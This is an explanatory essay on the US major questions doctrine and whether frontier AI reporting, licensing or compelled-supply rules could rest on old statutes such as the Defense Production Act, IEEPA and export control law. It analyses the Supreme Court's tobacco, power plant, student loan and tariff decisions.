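# The major questions doctrine and frontier AI rules made under old federal statutes

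## Why AI rules rest on old statutes and what courts ask of them

Under the major questions doctrine, American federal courts will not read a statute as giving the President or a federal agency a power of vast economic and political significance unless Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court first used the name in a majority opinion in 2022, in a case about carbon emissions from power plants, and traced the idea to older decisions, including one about tobacco. It relied on the doctrine again in 2023 to block a student loan forgiveness plan. In February 2026 it ruled that an emergency statute did not let the President impose tariffs, though the justices in the majority disagreed about whether they needed the doctrine to reach that result.

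Since 2023, two administrations have tried to monitor or restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the companies that build them. The major questions doctrine bears on these efforts because they rely on laws that were not written for that purpose. The laws cover wartime production, foreign emergencies and exports, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether any of them authorizes such efforts.

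### Where the government's power over a company comes from

A federal official needs legal authority to make a private company do something. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman had his commerce secretary seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because no statute allowed the seizure and the Constitution alone did not give him the power.

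Federal rules that bind AI companies at home usually rest on a statute. An executive order is mostly an instruction from the President to the people who work for him. He can use one to tell the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers, but a developer that refuses to report breaks the law only if a statute, or a regulation the department issued under a statute, requires it to. The Constitution gives the President some powers directly, chiefly over the armed forces and foreign relations, and the government may rely on them in a dispute over AI.

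When a statute gives an agency power, lawyers call it a delegation. Congress sets a goal and some limits, and the agency writes the detailed rules, which then bind companies much as the statute does. A separate constitutional rule, the nondelegation doctrine, limits how much lawmaking power Congress may hand over. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on that ground only in 1935, so in practice Congress can delegate in very broad terms.

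Congress often writes vague statutes, for two different reasons. Justice Elena Kagan gave one in her dissent in the 2022 power plant case, where she wrote that Congress knows it cannot foresee every problem and so gives an expert agency room to deal with new ones. Two former Federal Communications Commission officials who took part in negotiations over the Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave the other in Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023). Justice Antonin Scalia called that act a "model of ambiguity", and they recall that the ambiguity was essential to winning the votes. A vague phrase in an old law may therefore reflect a decision to trust an agency, or only a failure to agree. Judges who read the phrase decades later often cannot tell which, and much of the argument over the major questions doctrine is about what they should presume.

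### Why agencies use old laws for a new technology

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. The same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the President still opposed regulation.

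*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares three serious proposals: the SAFE AI Act (so far only a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would even require approval before any release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalizing what the Trump administration already does.

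The executive branch has not waited for Congress. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that on September 29 the White House announced a new order and an agreement with industry, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. One of the measures Saxena describes would require outside audits of advanced AI developers, but before either chamber had voted on a frontier AI law, the White House's SI Force had set frontier developers a deadline of December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

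When officials want a binding rule that Congress has not written, they look for authority in existing statutes. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) did this systematically in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. They looked for laws that could help the government track and license AI chips and the training and release of models. They thought the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers were among the most promising, and they also listed long shots such as the Atomic Energy Act and copyright law. They deliberately included laws that would face serious legal challenges. Their short answer to whether existing law could support a complete system of oversight was "no". They wrote that a licensing program for a transformative technology should not normally come from the executive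 alone.

A President has only modest power to act without naming a statute, as President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 shows. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he told several agencies to design a voluntary framework. Developers could use it to give the government access to "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced hacking abilities, for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the framework had to be voluntary to be lawful. A mandatory scheme needed either an existing statute, which Trump did not invoke, or a new one, and without a plausible statutory basis the courts would have blocked it at once. That seems right about the order,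 but it leaves open what an agency could do if it named a statute.

### The statutes

Three statutes come up again and again. The last column gives the few words on which an AI rule would most likely rest.

| Statute | Date | Original purpose | Words an AI rule would rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (DPA) | 1950 | To steer industry toward military needs during the Korean War | Title I: "allocate materials, services, and facilities"; section 705: obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" |
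| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | 1977 | To let the President control foreign-linked transactions in a declared emergency, with tighter limits than an earlier law from 1917 | "prevent or prohibit" dealings in property in which a foreign country or its national "has any interest" |
| Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) | 2018 | To put controls on exports of civilian technology with military uses on a permanent footing | control "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" |

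The DPA is the oldest of the three statutes, but its age is a little misleading because Congress has renewed it many times. Bullock and colleagues note that Congress has also repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense", which now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Three of the original seven titles survive, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes each one. Title I lets the President make companies accept federal contracts and put them first. Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including the power to collect information.

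Most of the DPA also expires unless Congress acts. In December 2025 Congress moved the date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A draft stopgap bill from August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move it again, to December 11. The draft would also extend a law on sharing information about cyber threats to that date, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, confirmed in November that a stopgap had extended that law's protections until then. Very probably the DPA was extended to December 11 too and is now days from lapsing.

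ECRA has the opposite problem, since it looks newer than it is. Congress passed it in 2018, but it continues a system of export controls that began as a wartime measure in the 1940s and carried on under the Export Control Act of 1949. Later statutes replaced that act, and the last of them lapsed. For most of the years between 1994 and 2018, presidents kept the export regulations in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA. A lawyer defending an AI rule under ECRA can therefore point to a recent vote of Congress, and a lawyer attacking it can answer that Congress was renewing a familiar system for controlling what leaves the country and wasn't thinking about the public release of a chatbot.

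### How courts read a statute, and what changed in 2024

In most cases judges use ordinary interpretation. They choose the best reading based on what the words meant when Congress enacted them, the provisions around them and the statute as a whole. For example, section 705 of the DPA lets the President get information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". That phrase is very broad, but it describes only how he may get information. On the purpose, the section refers to enforcing or administering the DPA. A judge deciding whether section 705 covers reports on AI training runs would have to read both parts together.

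For forty years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) gave agencies an advantage in court. If a statute was silent or ambiguous, judges had to accept the agency's reading so long as it was reasonable, even if they would have read the words differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute over a fisheries law that let the government require boats to carry federal observers. The agency had decided that herring boats must also pay the observers' wages, though the law was silent on that point for the herring fishery. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, particularly if the agency formed it early and has kept to it, but they owe it no deference merely because the text is unclear.

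*Loper Bright* left room for discretion that Congress expressly grants. When a statute empowers an agency to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable", the best reading may be that Congress wanted the agency to choose. The judge then sets the limits of that choice and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. This matters for AI because the central phrases of the Defense Production Act are of this type, letting the President act as he "deems necessary or appropriate". A challenger who relied on *Loper Bright* alone could find that the government's reading survives, since the text does grant that discretion. The major questions doctrine would then be the stronger argument.

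### The two steps

A court that applies the doctrine asks whether the question is major, and if it is, whether the authorization is clear.

The first step has no fixed test. In the power plant case, the Court reserved the doctrine for "extraordinary cases" and referred to decisions of vast economic and political significance. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, gave his own list, which the Brookings article quotes: a matter of great political significance, one that affects a significant portion of the economy, or one that would require billions of dollars in private spending. The two former officials predicted that lawyers would find something extraordinary in nearly every case, and that it would take years to learn where the line was.

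If the question is not major, the court interprets the statute in the ordinary way, and the government must still have the better reading. If it is major, the government must also show clear authorization, meaning text and context that make it plain Congress meant to give this particular power.

Suppose the Commerce Department required a licence under some loosely worded clause, and a judge thought the company's reading slightly better than the department's. Before 2024 the department would have won, as long as its reading was reasonable. Since *Loper Bright* it loses. Now suppose the judge thought the department's reading was slightly better. Under ordinary interpretation the department wins. Under the major questions doctrine it loses, because a slight edge is not clear authorization. The doctrine decides cases in that gap, where the government has the better of the argument but not by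 much. (Some justices would deny that there is a gap at all, and treat the demand for clarity as part of reading a statute sensibly in its context.)

The Brookings article's warning that the doctrine might sink "any effort by Congress or the White House" to regulate AI overstates the risk to Congress, because the doctrine is a rule about unclear statutes. If Congress passed a law that expressly required a licence to release a frontier model, a company might challenge it on constitutional grounds, but the licence requirement would have clear authorization. The doctrine could still threaten rules based on a new statute's vaguer clauses, but it could remove the entire legal basis for a rule made under a law from 1950 or 1977.

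### Three kinds of AI rule

Most of what the government has tried or threatened falls into three kinds of rule. Under a reporting rule, developers must tell the government about large training runs and safety test results. Under a release licence, a developer needs the government's permission to give some or all users access to a model. Under compelled supply, a developer must provide a model on the government's terms, or alter it to meet them.

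In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, powerful "dual-use foundation models". Companies had to report how they trained the models and protected the training, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a model), and how the models performed when testers tried to make them misbehave. According to a reconstruction by Bullock and colleagues, the department was relying mainly on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and the requirement took effect by late January 2024. In September 2024 the department proposed a formal regulation for regular reports. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map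 for AI Oversight*, before the department had finalized the regulation.

In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, floated a release licence similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Industry and others in the White House pushed back, and the June 2 order ruled out reading its own terms as creating such a system. But it left agencies' existing legal authority untouched. Ten days later, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, and public access to them ended. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and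 on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank openly hostile to the administration, calls the result a licensing system in all but name, though it concedes that no single step created one and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. This is hard to assess partly because outsiders cannot check the voluntary framework, which the administration had still not published in October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Whether a step was a legal command would matter a good deal to a court. An export control on two named models is a command under a statute, but a request that OpenAI chose to accept may not be one.

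The government has so far only threatened to compel the supply of an AI model. In February 2026 the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic over a contract to provide AI services on classified systems, and officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make the company supply its model on the department's terms. The administration then went to court to defend a different measure, its designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", which pushes government contractors away from the company's products. Because the designation does not require Anthropic to supply anything, that dispute does not test whether the DPA, a law about steel and munitions, lets the President requisition a language model.

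## The tobacco, power plant and student loan decisions

The closest guide to how the Supreme Court would treat any of these AI rules is its rulings on three earlier attempts to base a large new policy on a broadly worded law. The government lost all three cases, but for different reasons. An AI rule could be as ambitious as one of these policies without having the features that persuaded the justices to strike that policy down.

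### Cigarettes as drug-delivery devices

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate "drugs" and "devices", both defined to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". In August 1996 the FDA concluded that nicotine was a drug in this sense and that cigarettes and smokeless tobacco were devices for delivering it. The agency had received more than 700,000 comments on the proposal, its record. Solicitor General Seth Waxman later told the justices that the rulemaking was the most extensive in the FDA's history, according to the transcript in LSU's *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*.

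The word "intended" posed a problem for the FDA because tobacco companies did not sell cigarettes as medicine. The agency inferred intent because nicotine's effects on the brain were so well known that any manufacturer must expect them, people smoked mainly to get those effects, and the companies' own research showed that they had designed cigarettes to deliver an active dose.

The resulting rule was fairly mild. Shops could not sell tobacco to anyone under 18 and had to check the photo ID of customers under 27. Vending machines were allowed only in places closed to minors. Most printed advertisements had to be plain black text on white, and companies could no longer put brand names on T-shirts or use them to sponsor sports events. The agency aimed the rule at children because 82 percent of adult smokers had tried their first cigarette before turning 18, and it thought that people who did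 not start young would probably never start.

Tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the majority opinion, which the Sandra Day O'Connor Institute's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* reproduces. Without deciding whether nicotine met the definition of a drug, she assumed for the sake of argument that the FDA could be right about "intended" and asked what else would follow.

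If the act covered tobacco, she argued, the FDA would have to ban it. The act allows a drug or device on the market only if it is safe for its intended use, and the FDA had just found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. The act also outlaws any device that is dangerous to health when people use it as the label suggests. And it requires the FDA to sort devices into classes by risk, which would put cigarettes in the class that needs approval before sale. The agency could not grant that approval without a reasonable assurance of safety. In 1972, an FDA commissioner had told a Senate subcommittee that cigarettes would have to come off the market if the act covered them.

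Congress had clearly decided that tobacco products should stay on the market. Since 1965 it had passed six laws about tobacco and health, all on the assumption that adults would go on buying cigarettes. Among other things, these laws required warnings on packets, banned tobacco advertising on radio and television, and made some federal grants depend on states' outlawing sales to minors. The FDA's reading would therefore have required a ban that Congress had repeatedly ruled out.

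The FDA had anticipated this. It conceded that tobacco was unsafe "as that term is conventionally understood", but argued that it should also weigh what would happen if cigarettes vanished. Millions of addicts would go into withdrawal, the health system might not cope, and a black market would sell something worse. The FDA reasoned that a ban would be more dangerous, so leaving cigarettes on sale could count as "safe". In the part of the opinion that LSU's *Reading a case closely* annotates for students, O'Connor answered that the act instead weighs a product's benefit to the person who uses it against the risk to that person. For cigarettes to pass, the FDA would have to count satisfying an addiction as a health benefit, even though addiction was the harm it was trying to prevent. She wrote that tobacco products "simply do not fit" the act.

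She then turned to history. The FDA's predecessor had announced in 1914 that it had no power over tobacco unless the seller made medical claims for it, and the FDA repeated this to Congress for decades. In 1964 the health secretary urged Congress not to extend the act to smoking products, because that might outlaw cigarettes altogether, and he cited the experience of Prohibition. Congress considered bills in 1929, 1963 and 1965 to give the agency that power, but passed none of them. Because Congress wrote its tobacco laws knowing that the FDA disclaimed authority, O'Connor concluded that it had in effect ratified the disclaimer.

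The passages that lawyers now cite from the tobacco case mattered less to the decision at the time. O'Connor wrote that judges should use common sense about how Congress would delegate a decision of such "economic and political magnitude", and that in extraordinary cases they may have reason to hesitate before finding an implicit delegation. In the power plant case, 22 years later, Chief Justice John Roberts treated this hesitation as the source of a separate rule. Justice Elena Kagan replied that O'Connor had only been explaining why the Court would not defer to the FDA under *Chevron*. Kagan's reading of the 2000 opinion seems better, because O'Connor had already found that Congress had spoken directly to the question and denied the FDA authority over tobacco, so she did not need a presumption to reach her result.

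Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the four dissenters. *Supreme Court rules that FDA cannot regulate tobacco industry*, a BMJ news report, quotes his view that this drug and device threatened life "far more than most". He argued that the words of the act covered nicotine, that its purpose was to protect health, and that nothing in it obliged the FDA to choose the most drastic remedy, a ban. The last point was his strongest, since the agency already let doctors use highly toxic cancer drugs. O'Connor answered that those drugs help some patients more than they harm them, whereas the FDA had identified no therapeutic use for cigarettes. That distinction is fair, but it leaves the majority saying that the FDA could do nothing about cigarettes because it had proved them too dangerous. The dissent has much more difficulty explaining the six later laws.

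Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes that the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco products, nine years after the ruling. The act also barred the agency from banning cigarettes outright, which resolved the central problem in the case. The FDA reissued most of its 1996 restrictions in 2010.

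Like the tobacco rule, an AI rule would probably fit the literal words of a broad old statute that Congress wrote without the product in mind. The Defense Production Act (DPA) covers "services", and a company that answers queries with a model on its own servers is supplying a service in the ordinary sense. But an AI rule would most likely face nothing like the six tobacco laws, because without a general statute on frontier AI, there is no later scheme for the rule to contradict. A challenger could still point to the original law's silence, but that silence is weaker evidence here than it was in 2000. Congress knew about cigarettes in 1938, and it would have been strange to regulate such a large industry without mentioning it, whereas Congress could not have deliberately left language models out of a law in 1950.

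### Coal and the "best system of emission reduction"

The Clean Air Act of 1970 tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit pollution from sources such as power plants. Section 111(d) applies to existing plants' emissions of pollutants that the act's other main programs do not cover. The EPA first picks the "best system of emission reduction" that experience has "adequately demonstrated", taking into account cost, energy needs and other effects. It then works out how far a plant could cut its emissions by using that system. The states write the rules for each plant, but they have to meet the EPA's figure.

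In 2015 the Obama administration used section 111(d) to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, in the Clean Power Plan. The EPA's "best system" had three components. The first was for coal plants to burn their fuel a little more efficiently, but the EPA said this would achieve little because the plants were already close to their best. Most of the cuts would come from the other two, which moved electricity production from coal to natural gas, and from both to wind and solar. The EPA called this generation shifting. A coal plant could comply by running less, by building or investing in cleaner plants, or by buying credits from others that had cut their emissions, as in a cap-and-trade scheme.

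The EPA then chose how much shifting was reasonable. It projected that coal's share of the country's electricity could fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030, and it turned that projection into emission limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them by improving its own equipment. The limits were even tighter than those the EPA set at the same time for new plants. The agency expected the rule to impose billions of dollars in compliance costs, close dozens of coal plants and eliminate tens of thousands of jobs.

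The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016, and in 2019 the Trump administration repealed it, arguing that section 111 covered only measures a plant could take at its own site. The EPA relied on the major questions doctrine to justify repealing its own earlier rule. An appeals court threw out the repeal in January 2021. The Biden administration did not want the old plan back and began work on a new one, but the states and coal companies that had defended the repeal asked the Supreme Court to hear the case anyway. By then power companies had cut their emissions by more than the plan would have required.

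In the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), six justices held that section 111(d) did not authorize the plan. Roberts began by explaining why the case was extraordinary, and only then turned to the words of the statute. He gave several reasons:

- The provision was obscure. The EPA had used section 111(d) for only four pollutants since 1970, and Congress had designed it to fill gaps.
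- The method was new. Earlier limits had always started from something a plant could install or do to run more cleanly, such as a filter or a scrubber. Now the EPA was deciding how much coal the country should burn.
- The subject was outside the agency's usual work. In a budget request the EPA had told Congress that understanding trends in electricity transmission and storage took expertise it had not traditionally needed.
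- Congress had considered cap-and-trade schemes for carbon several times and had not enacted one. It had not passed a carbon tax either.

The government argued that the statute limited the EPA's power, because the agency had to consider cost and grid reliability and so could never order a ruinous amount of generation shifting. Roberts thought this weakened the government's case, because deciding how high energy prices could go before they became exorbitant was exactly the kind of power Congress would have kept for itself. An agency that defends an AI rule by promising to use its power moderately should expect the same reply.

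Roberts then asked whether the statute clearly authorized the plan. He accepted that a scheme for shifting generation could be a "system" in the dictionary sense, but said that almost anything could be, and that without context the word was "an empty vessel". The government pointed out that the Clean Air Act uses "system" to describe its cap-and-trade program for acid rain. Roberts answered that Congress had set the cap in that program and let companies trade to meet it, while under section 111 the EPA would set the cap wherever it saw fit. He added that Congress had written trading into other parts of the act in 1990, when the idea was new and popular, but not into section 111.

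Kagan's dissent, which Justices Breyer and Sonia Sotomayor joined, is strongest where it compares this case with the tobacco case. The FDA's reading had conflicted with the rest of its own statute and with six later ones, but the majority here could name no provision that the Clean Power Plan contradicted. If anything, the text favored the EPA. Several parts of the Clean Air Act limit the agency to "technology", but section 111(d) does not. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to choose the best "technological" system for new plants and left that word out for existing ones. Kagan wrote that "system" was broad but not vague. She also argued that section 111(d) could be important even though it was a backstop.

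Kagan also disputed the size of the plan. The majority had cited a forecast that it would cost the economy at least a trillion dollars by 2040, which she noted was a few tenths of one percent of output. The EPA had expected benefits several times larger than the costs. And since the industry had met the target without any rule, the plan would have changed very little. The majority did not really answer this last argument. It focused more on the power the EPA claimed, which could have supported a much harsher rule later, than on what this rule would have done. Under the same approach, a mild licence requirement for AI could still look major if the reading of the statute behind it would also support a severe one.

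Kagan was probably right, under traditional methods of interpretation, that the failed climate bills were poor evidence of what an earlier Congress meant. Even in the tobacco case, the Court had said it was not relying on Congress's failure to act. But the majority used the bills for a different purpose, to show that the country was still arguing about the policy. Roberts took that as a reason to doubt that Congress had already settled it in a vague phrase.

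The Court did not decide whether "system" covers only measures at the plant itself, and it did not question the EPA's power to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants. In a footnote, it doubted that the agency could order coal plants to convert to gas. Kagan objected that this left the actual limit on the agency's power unclear. She pointed out that ordinary technological controls could hurt coal more than the Clean Power Plan. The Trump administration had concluded that requiring carbon-capture equipment would almost certainly close every coal plant it applied to.

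The Biden administration's EPA tested that in 2024 with a new rule under section 111. Congress had subsidized clean electricity heavily in the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 but had given the agency no power to shift generation. The rule required coal plants that planned to run beyond 2038 to cut their emissions by as much as capturing 90 percent of their carbon would. This was expensive, but a single plant could do it with equipment on its own site. In October 2024 the Supreme Court declined to suspend the rule while the lawsuits against it continued. The Trump administration proposed to repeal it in June 2025, so the justices may never decide whether it was lawful.

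The most likely similarity between an AI rule and the Clean Power Plan is that Congress has not passed bills with similar aims. If the Commerce Department required approval before any release of an advanced model, it would do by regulation what the MONITOR Act would do by statute, and a challenger would compare the two texts. The government could answer that the AI bills are still pending and Congress has not rejected them, but Roberts's treatment of the climate bills weakens that argument. He counted one of them as rejected even though it had passed the House in 2009 and died without a vote in the Senate.

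An AI rule would most likely not rest on an obscure provision. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) is devoted to export controls, and the Commerce Department applies them every day. The emergency statute, IEEPA, is used even more heavily. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court's tariff case, Roberts observed that presidents have regularly invoked IEEPA and that dozens of emergencies under it remain in force. A government lawyer could fairly argue that both laws are in regular use. That would not be a complete defence, since the Court ruled against the tariffs even though they relied on IEEPA, but it would remove one of the main reasons the Court gave for its suspicion in the 2022 power plant case.

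### Student loans and the power to "waive or modify"

The Higher Education Relief Opportunities for Students Act of 2003, or HEROES Act, was only 19 years old when the Biden administration relied on it to cancel student debt. Congress passed it with soldiers in mind, in the early months of the Iraq war. It lets the education secretary "waive or modify any statutory or regulatory provision" that applies to federal student aid, as the secretary "deems necessary" in connection with a war, a military operation or a national emergency. The waivers are meant to keep the emergency from leaving the people affected worse off financially in relation to their loans.

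Two presidents declared COVID-19 a national emergency, and under both the Education Department used the act to let most borrowers stop making payments (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Invalidates Student Loan Cancellation Policy Under the HEROES Act*). In August 2022 Secretary Miguel Cardona announced a plan to cancel up to $10,000 in federal loans for borrowers under an income limit, or up to $20,000 if they had received Pell grants, the federal grants for poorer students. About 43 million people qualified, at an estimated cost of $430 billion. The department's whole loan portfolio was $1.6 trillion at the end of 2022 (Congressional Research Service, 2023), so the plan would have cancelled more than a quarter of it.

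The government argued that the text covered this easily. Federal loan rules already cancel debts in certain cases, such as when a borrower dies, becomes permanently disabled or is defrauded by a college. The secretary said he was waiving the limits in those rules and modifying them to also cover borrowers hurt by the pandemic. He had found that many of them would fall behind when payments resumed.

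Six states and two borrowers sued. The states first had to show that cancelling other people's debts injured them, and the case nearly failed on this point. The Court found an injury to Missouri because a nonprofit corporation that the state had created would lose some of the fees it earned for servicing the loans (Paul, Weiss, 2023). The three dissenters thought this did not injure Missouri. An AI developer that had to get a licence or hand over a model would not face this problem, because the rule would apply directly to it.

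The Supreme Court decided *Biden v. Nebraska* on June 30, 2023, exactly a year after the power plant decision. The vote was 6–3 and Roberts wrote the opinion, as Frost Brown Todd's *Student Loan Relief Denied in 6-3 Decision by the Supreme Court* reports. He reversed the order he had used in the power plant case, first reading the words of the statute in the ordinary way and finding that they did not authorize the plan.

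Roberts reasoned that to "modify" means to make modest adjustments. Earlier secretaries had used the HEROES Act that way, to cut paperwork for borrowers or extend a deadline. Cardona had created a new program that forgave debts on terms found nowhere in the existing law, and it reached nearly every borrower in the country. The power to "waive" did not justify the program either. Earlier secretaries had named a legal requirement and said that it no longer applied, but Cardona could not name one whose removal would by itself cancel anyone's loan. He had to remove the old conditions and write new ones, with his own income limits and dollar amounts. The government pointed to another provision, under which the secretary must publish the terms that will apply in place of whatever he has waived or modified. Roberts read that provision as requiring the secretary to report changes, without giving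 him the power to invent them.

That was enough to decide the case, but the Court also applied the major questions doctrine, mainly to answer the dissent. No secretary had ever claimed a power of this size under the act. The plan would have cost about ten times as much as the pandemic eviction ban, which the Court had blocked in 2021. Congress had considered dozens of student loan bills in a single recent session without enacting anything like the plan, and in 2023 both houses voted to overturn it, though President Biden vetoed their resolution. The majority rejected the government's arguments that emergency statutes deserve a broader reading and that the doctrine should apply only when an agency regulates people, not when it gives them money. Under the doctrine, the secretary needed clear authorization, and Roberts had already found that the act did not authorize the plan.

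As Dechert's *'Modify' Means Modify* explains, ordinary interpretation guided the analysis and the doctrine reinforced it. That reinforcement matters to readers who are not convinced by the first half of the opinion, and there are good reasons not to be. Kagan, again in dissent, read the two verbs together. The secretary could "modify" a provision, which means changing it, or "waive" it, which means removing it altogether. She argued that it would be odd for Congress to allow the smallest change and the most complete one but forbid everything in between. On her reading, the phrase let the secretary replace a requirement with a milder one, and Congress had written it so that he could deal with unforeseen emergencies.

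This is a serious argument, and a judge could think it slightly better than the majority's. Such a judge would have to uphold the plan under ordinary interpretation but not under the major questions doctrine, which in this way made the result safe against disagreement about two verbs. (Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately to argue that the doctrine is itself a part of ordinary reading.)

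On the day of the ruling, Biden announced that his administration would try again under a different law, the Higher Education Act of 1965, which lets the education secretary "compromise, waive, or release" claims on student loans. The Education Department spent more than a year writing the new rules, then withdrew its proposals in December 2024, shortly before Biden left office. It had also created a more generous repayment plan, SAVE, under which low-income borrowers would pay less each month and could have the remaining balance forgiven sooner. Federal courts blocked the plan in 2024, and in 2025 Congress passed a law to phase it out. The administration had the most success with ordinary forgiveness, where the statutes were clearest. Programs that Congress had already written into law, such as the one for public servants, continued throughout and cancelled well over $100 billion of debt.

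The feature of the loan plan that an AI rule would most likely share is the leap from a modest practice to a sweeping one under a broad grant of discretion. The HEROES Act's "deems necessary" closely resembles the DPA's "deems necessary or appropriate", the kind of express grant that survived *Loper Bright*. *Nebraska* suggests that such wording has limits. The secretary's judgment about what was necessary could guide how he used his powers to waive and modify, but it could not turn them into a different power. A President who deems a safer language model necessary would still have to show that the DPA's verbs, such as "allocate", include making a company retrain one.

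An AI rule would most likely lack an official cost figure like the one in the student loan case. Cancelling loans gives up money that borrowers owe to the Treasury, so the government's own accounts showed an enormous cost. A reporting rule would cost each developer some staff time and legal fees. A release licence could be far more expensive, because delaying a leading model by a few months might cost its developer billions of dollars, but that loss would be private and each side would bring its own estimate. The developer would have to prove the size of the loss before relying on it, probably with sales forecasts that it would rather keep confidential.

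## Why judges demand clear authorization, and the 2026 tariff ruling

Judges normally give a statute its best reading, so a judge who also demands clear authorization has to explain why. In the power plant case, Chief Justice Roberts gave two reasons, the separation of powers and "a practical understanding of legislative intent", without saying which mattered more. The other justices have argued about the justification ever since, most fully in the February 2026 tariff case, in which seven justices wrote opinions.

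The reason judges demand clear authorization determines how hard the doctrine is to overcome. If the doctrine protects Congress's power, it can defeat an AI rule even when the government has the better reading of the statute. If it only helps judges work out what Congress meant, good evidence of that meaning should be enough to overcome it. And if judges can already work out what Congress meant through ordinary interpretation, the doctrine is either useless or harmful.

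### Gorsuch: protecting Congress

Justice Gorsuch begins with Article I of the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Officials who act under a statute use power that Congress has delegated to them, so he treats Congress as an employer and the officials as its agents. An agent with loosely worded instructions has an incentive to read them broadly. An ordinary employer who objects can change the instructions, but Congress often cannot, because the President can veto the bill. Gorsuch concludes that officials who claim an extraordinary power must point to clear authority for it. He calls this a "dice-loading" rule and accepts that it puts the officials at a disadvantage.

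Capozzi (2025), in *In Defense of the Major Questions Doctrine*, imagines a new member of Congress whose party controls both houses and dislikes a new climate rule. Both houses vote to repeal the statute behind the rule, then the rule itself, then the agency's funding, and the President vetoes all three bills. In 2023, President Biden similarly vetoed the resolution against his student loan plan. A court's mistakes are therefore harder to correct when they favor the President. If a court wrongly denies him a power, he can ask Congress for it and sign the bill if it passes, but if a court wrongly grants him one, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to take it back. This is the best argument for the doctrine, though it assumes that Congress is able to pass a bill granting the power.

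Gorsuch treats the major questions doctrine as a close relative of the nondelegation doctrine, but the first concerns whether Congress delegated a power and the second whether it may. Capozzi sees the major questions doctrine as a way for courts to avoid ruling on the constitutional limit on delegation. If the Constitution requires Congress to settle important questions itself, a very broad reading of a vague statute might make the statute unconstitutional, and courts have long preferred readings that avoid that. The doctrine is also less disruptive, because it blocks only the new rule, while striking down an old statute would endanger decades of rules made under it.

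Gorsuch collects cases about English guilds, town governments and railroad commissions to show that the idea behind the major questions doctrine is older than its name. In one case from the 1850s, the town of Cahaba, Alabama, had a charter that let it license liquor sellers. It set the price of a licence at $1,000, fined a man who did not buy one, and eventually jailed him for not paying the fine. The court sided with the man because so high a price amounted to a ban, which the charter did not expressly allow. An AI developer could make the same argument against licence conditions that no model could meet, even under a statute that mentions licences.

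Justice Barrett makes the main objection. She asks why judges should stand between Congress and the President when the Constitution allows Congress to give the President a power. Gorsuch's approach sometimes requires a judge to reject the most natural reading of a statute for an "inferior-but-tenable" one, which is hard to reconcile with respect for Congress. Gorsuch answers that courts already require clear language elsewhere, for example before reading a law to apply retroactively or to waive the government's immunity from lawsuits. Barrett doesn't propose abandoning those rules, but she is skeptical of adding new ones.

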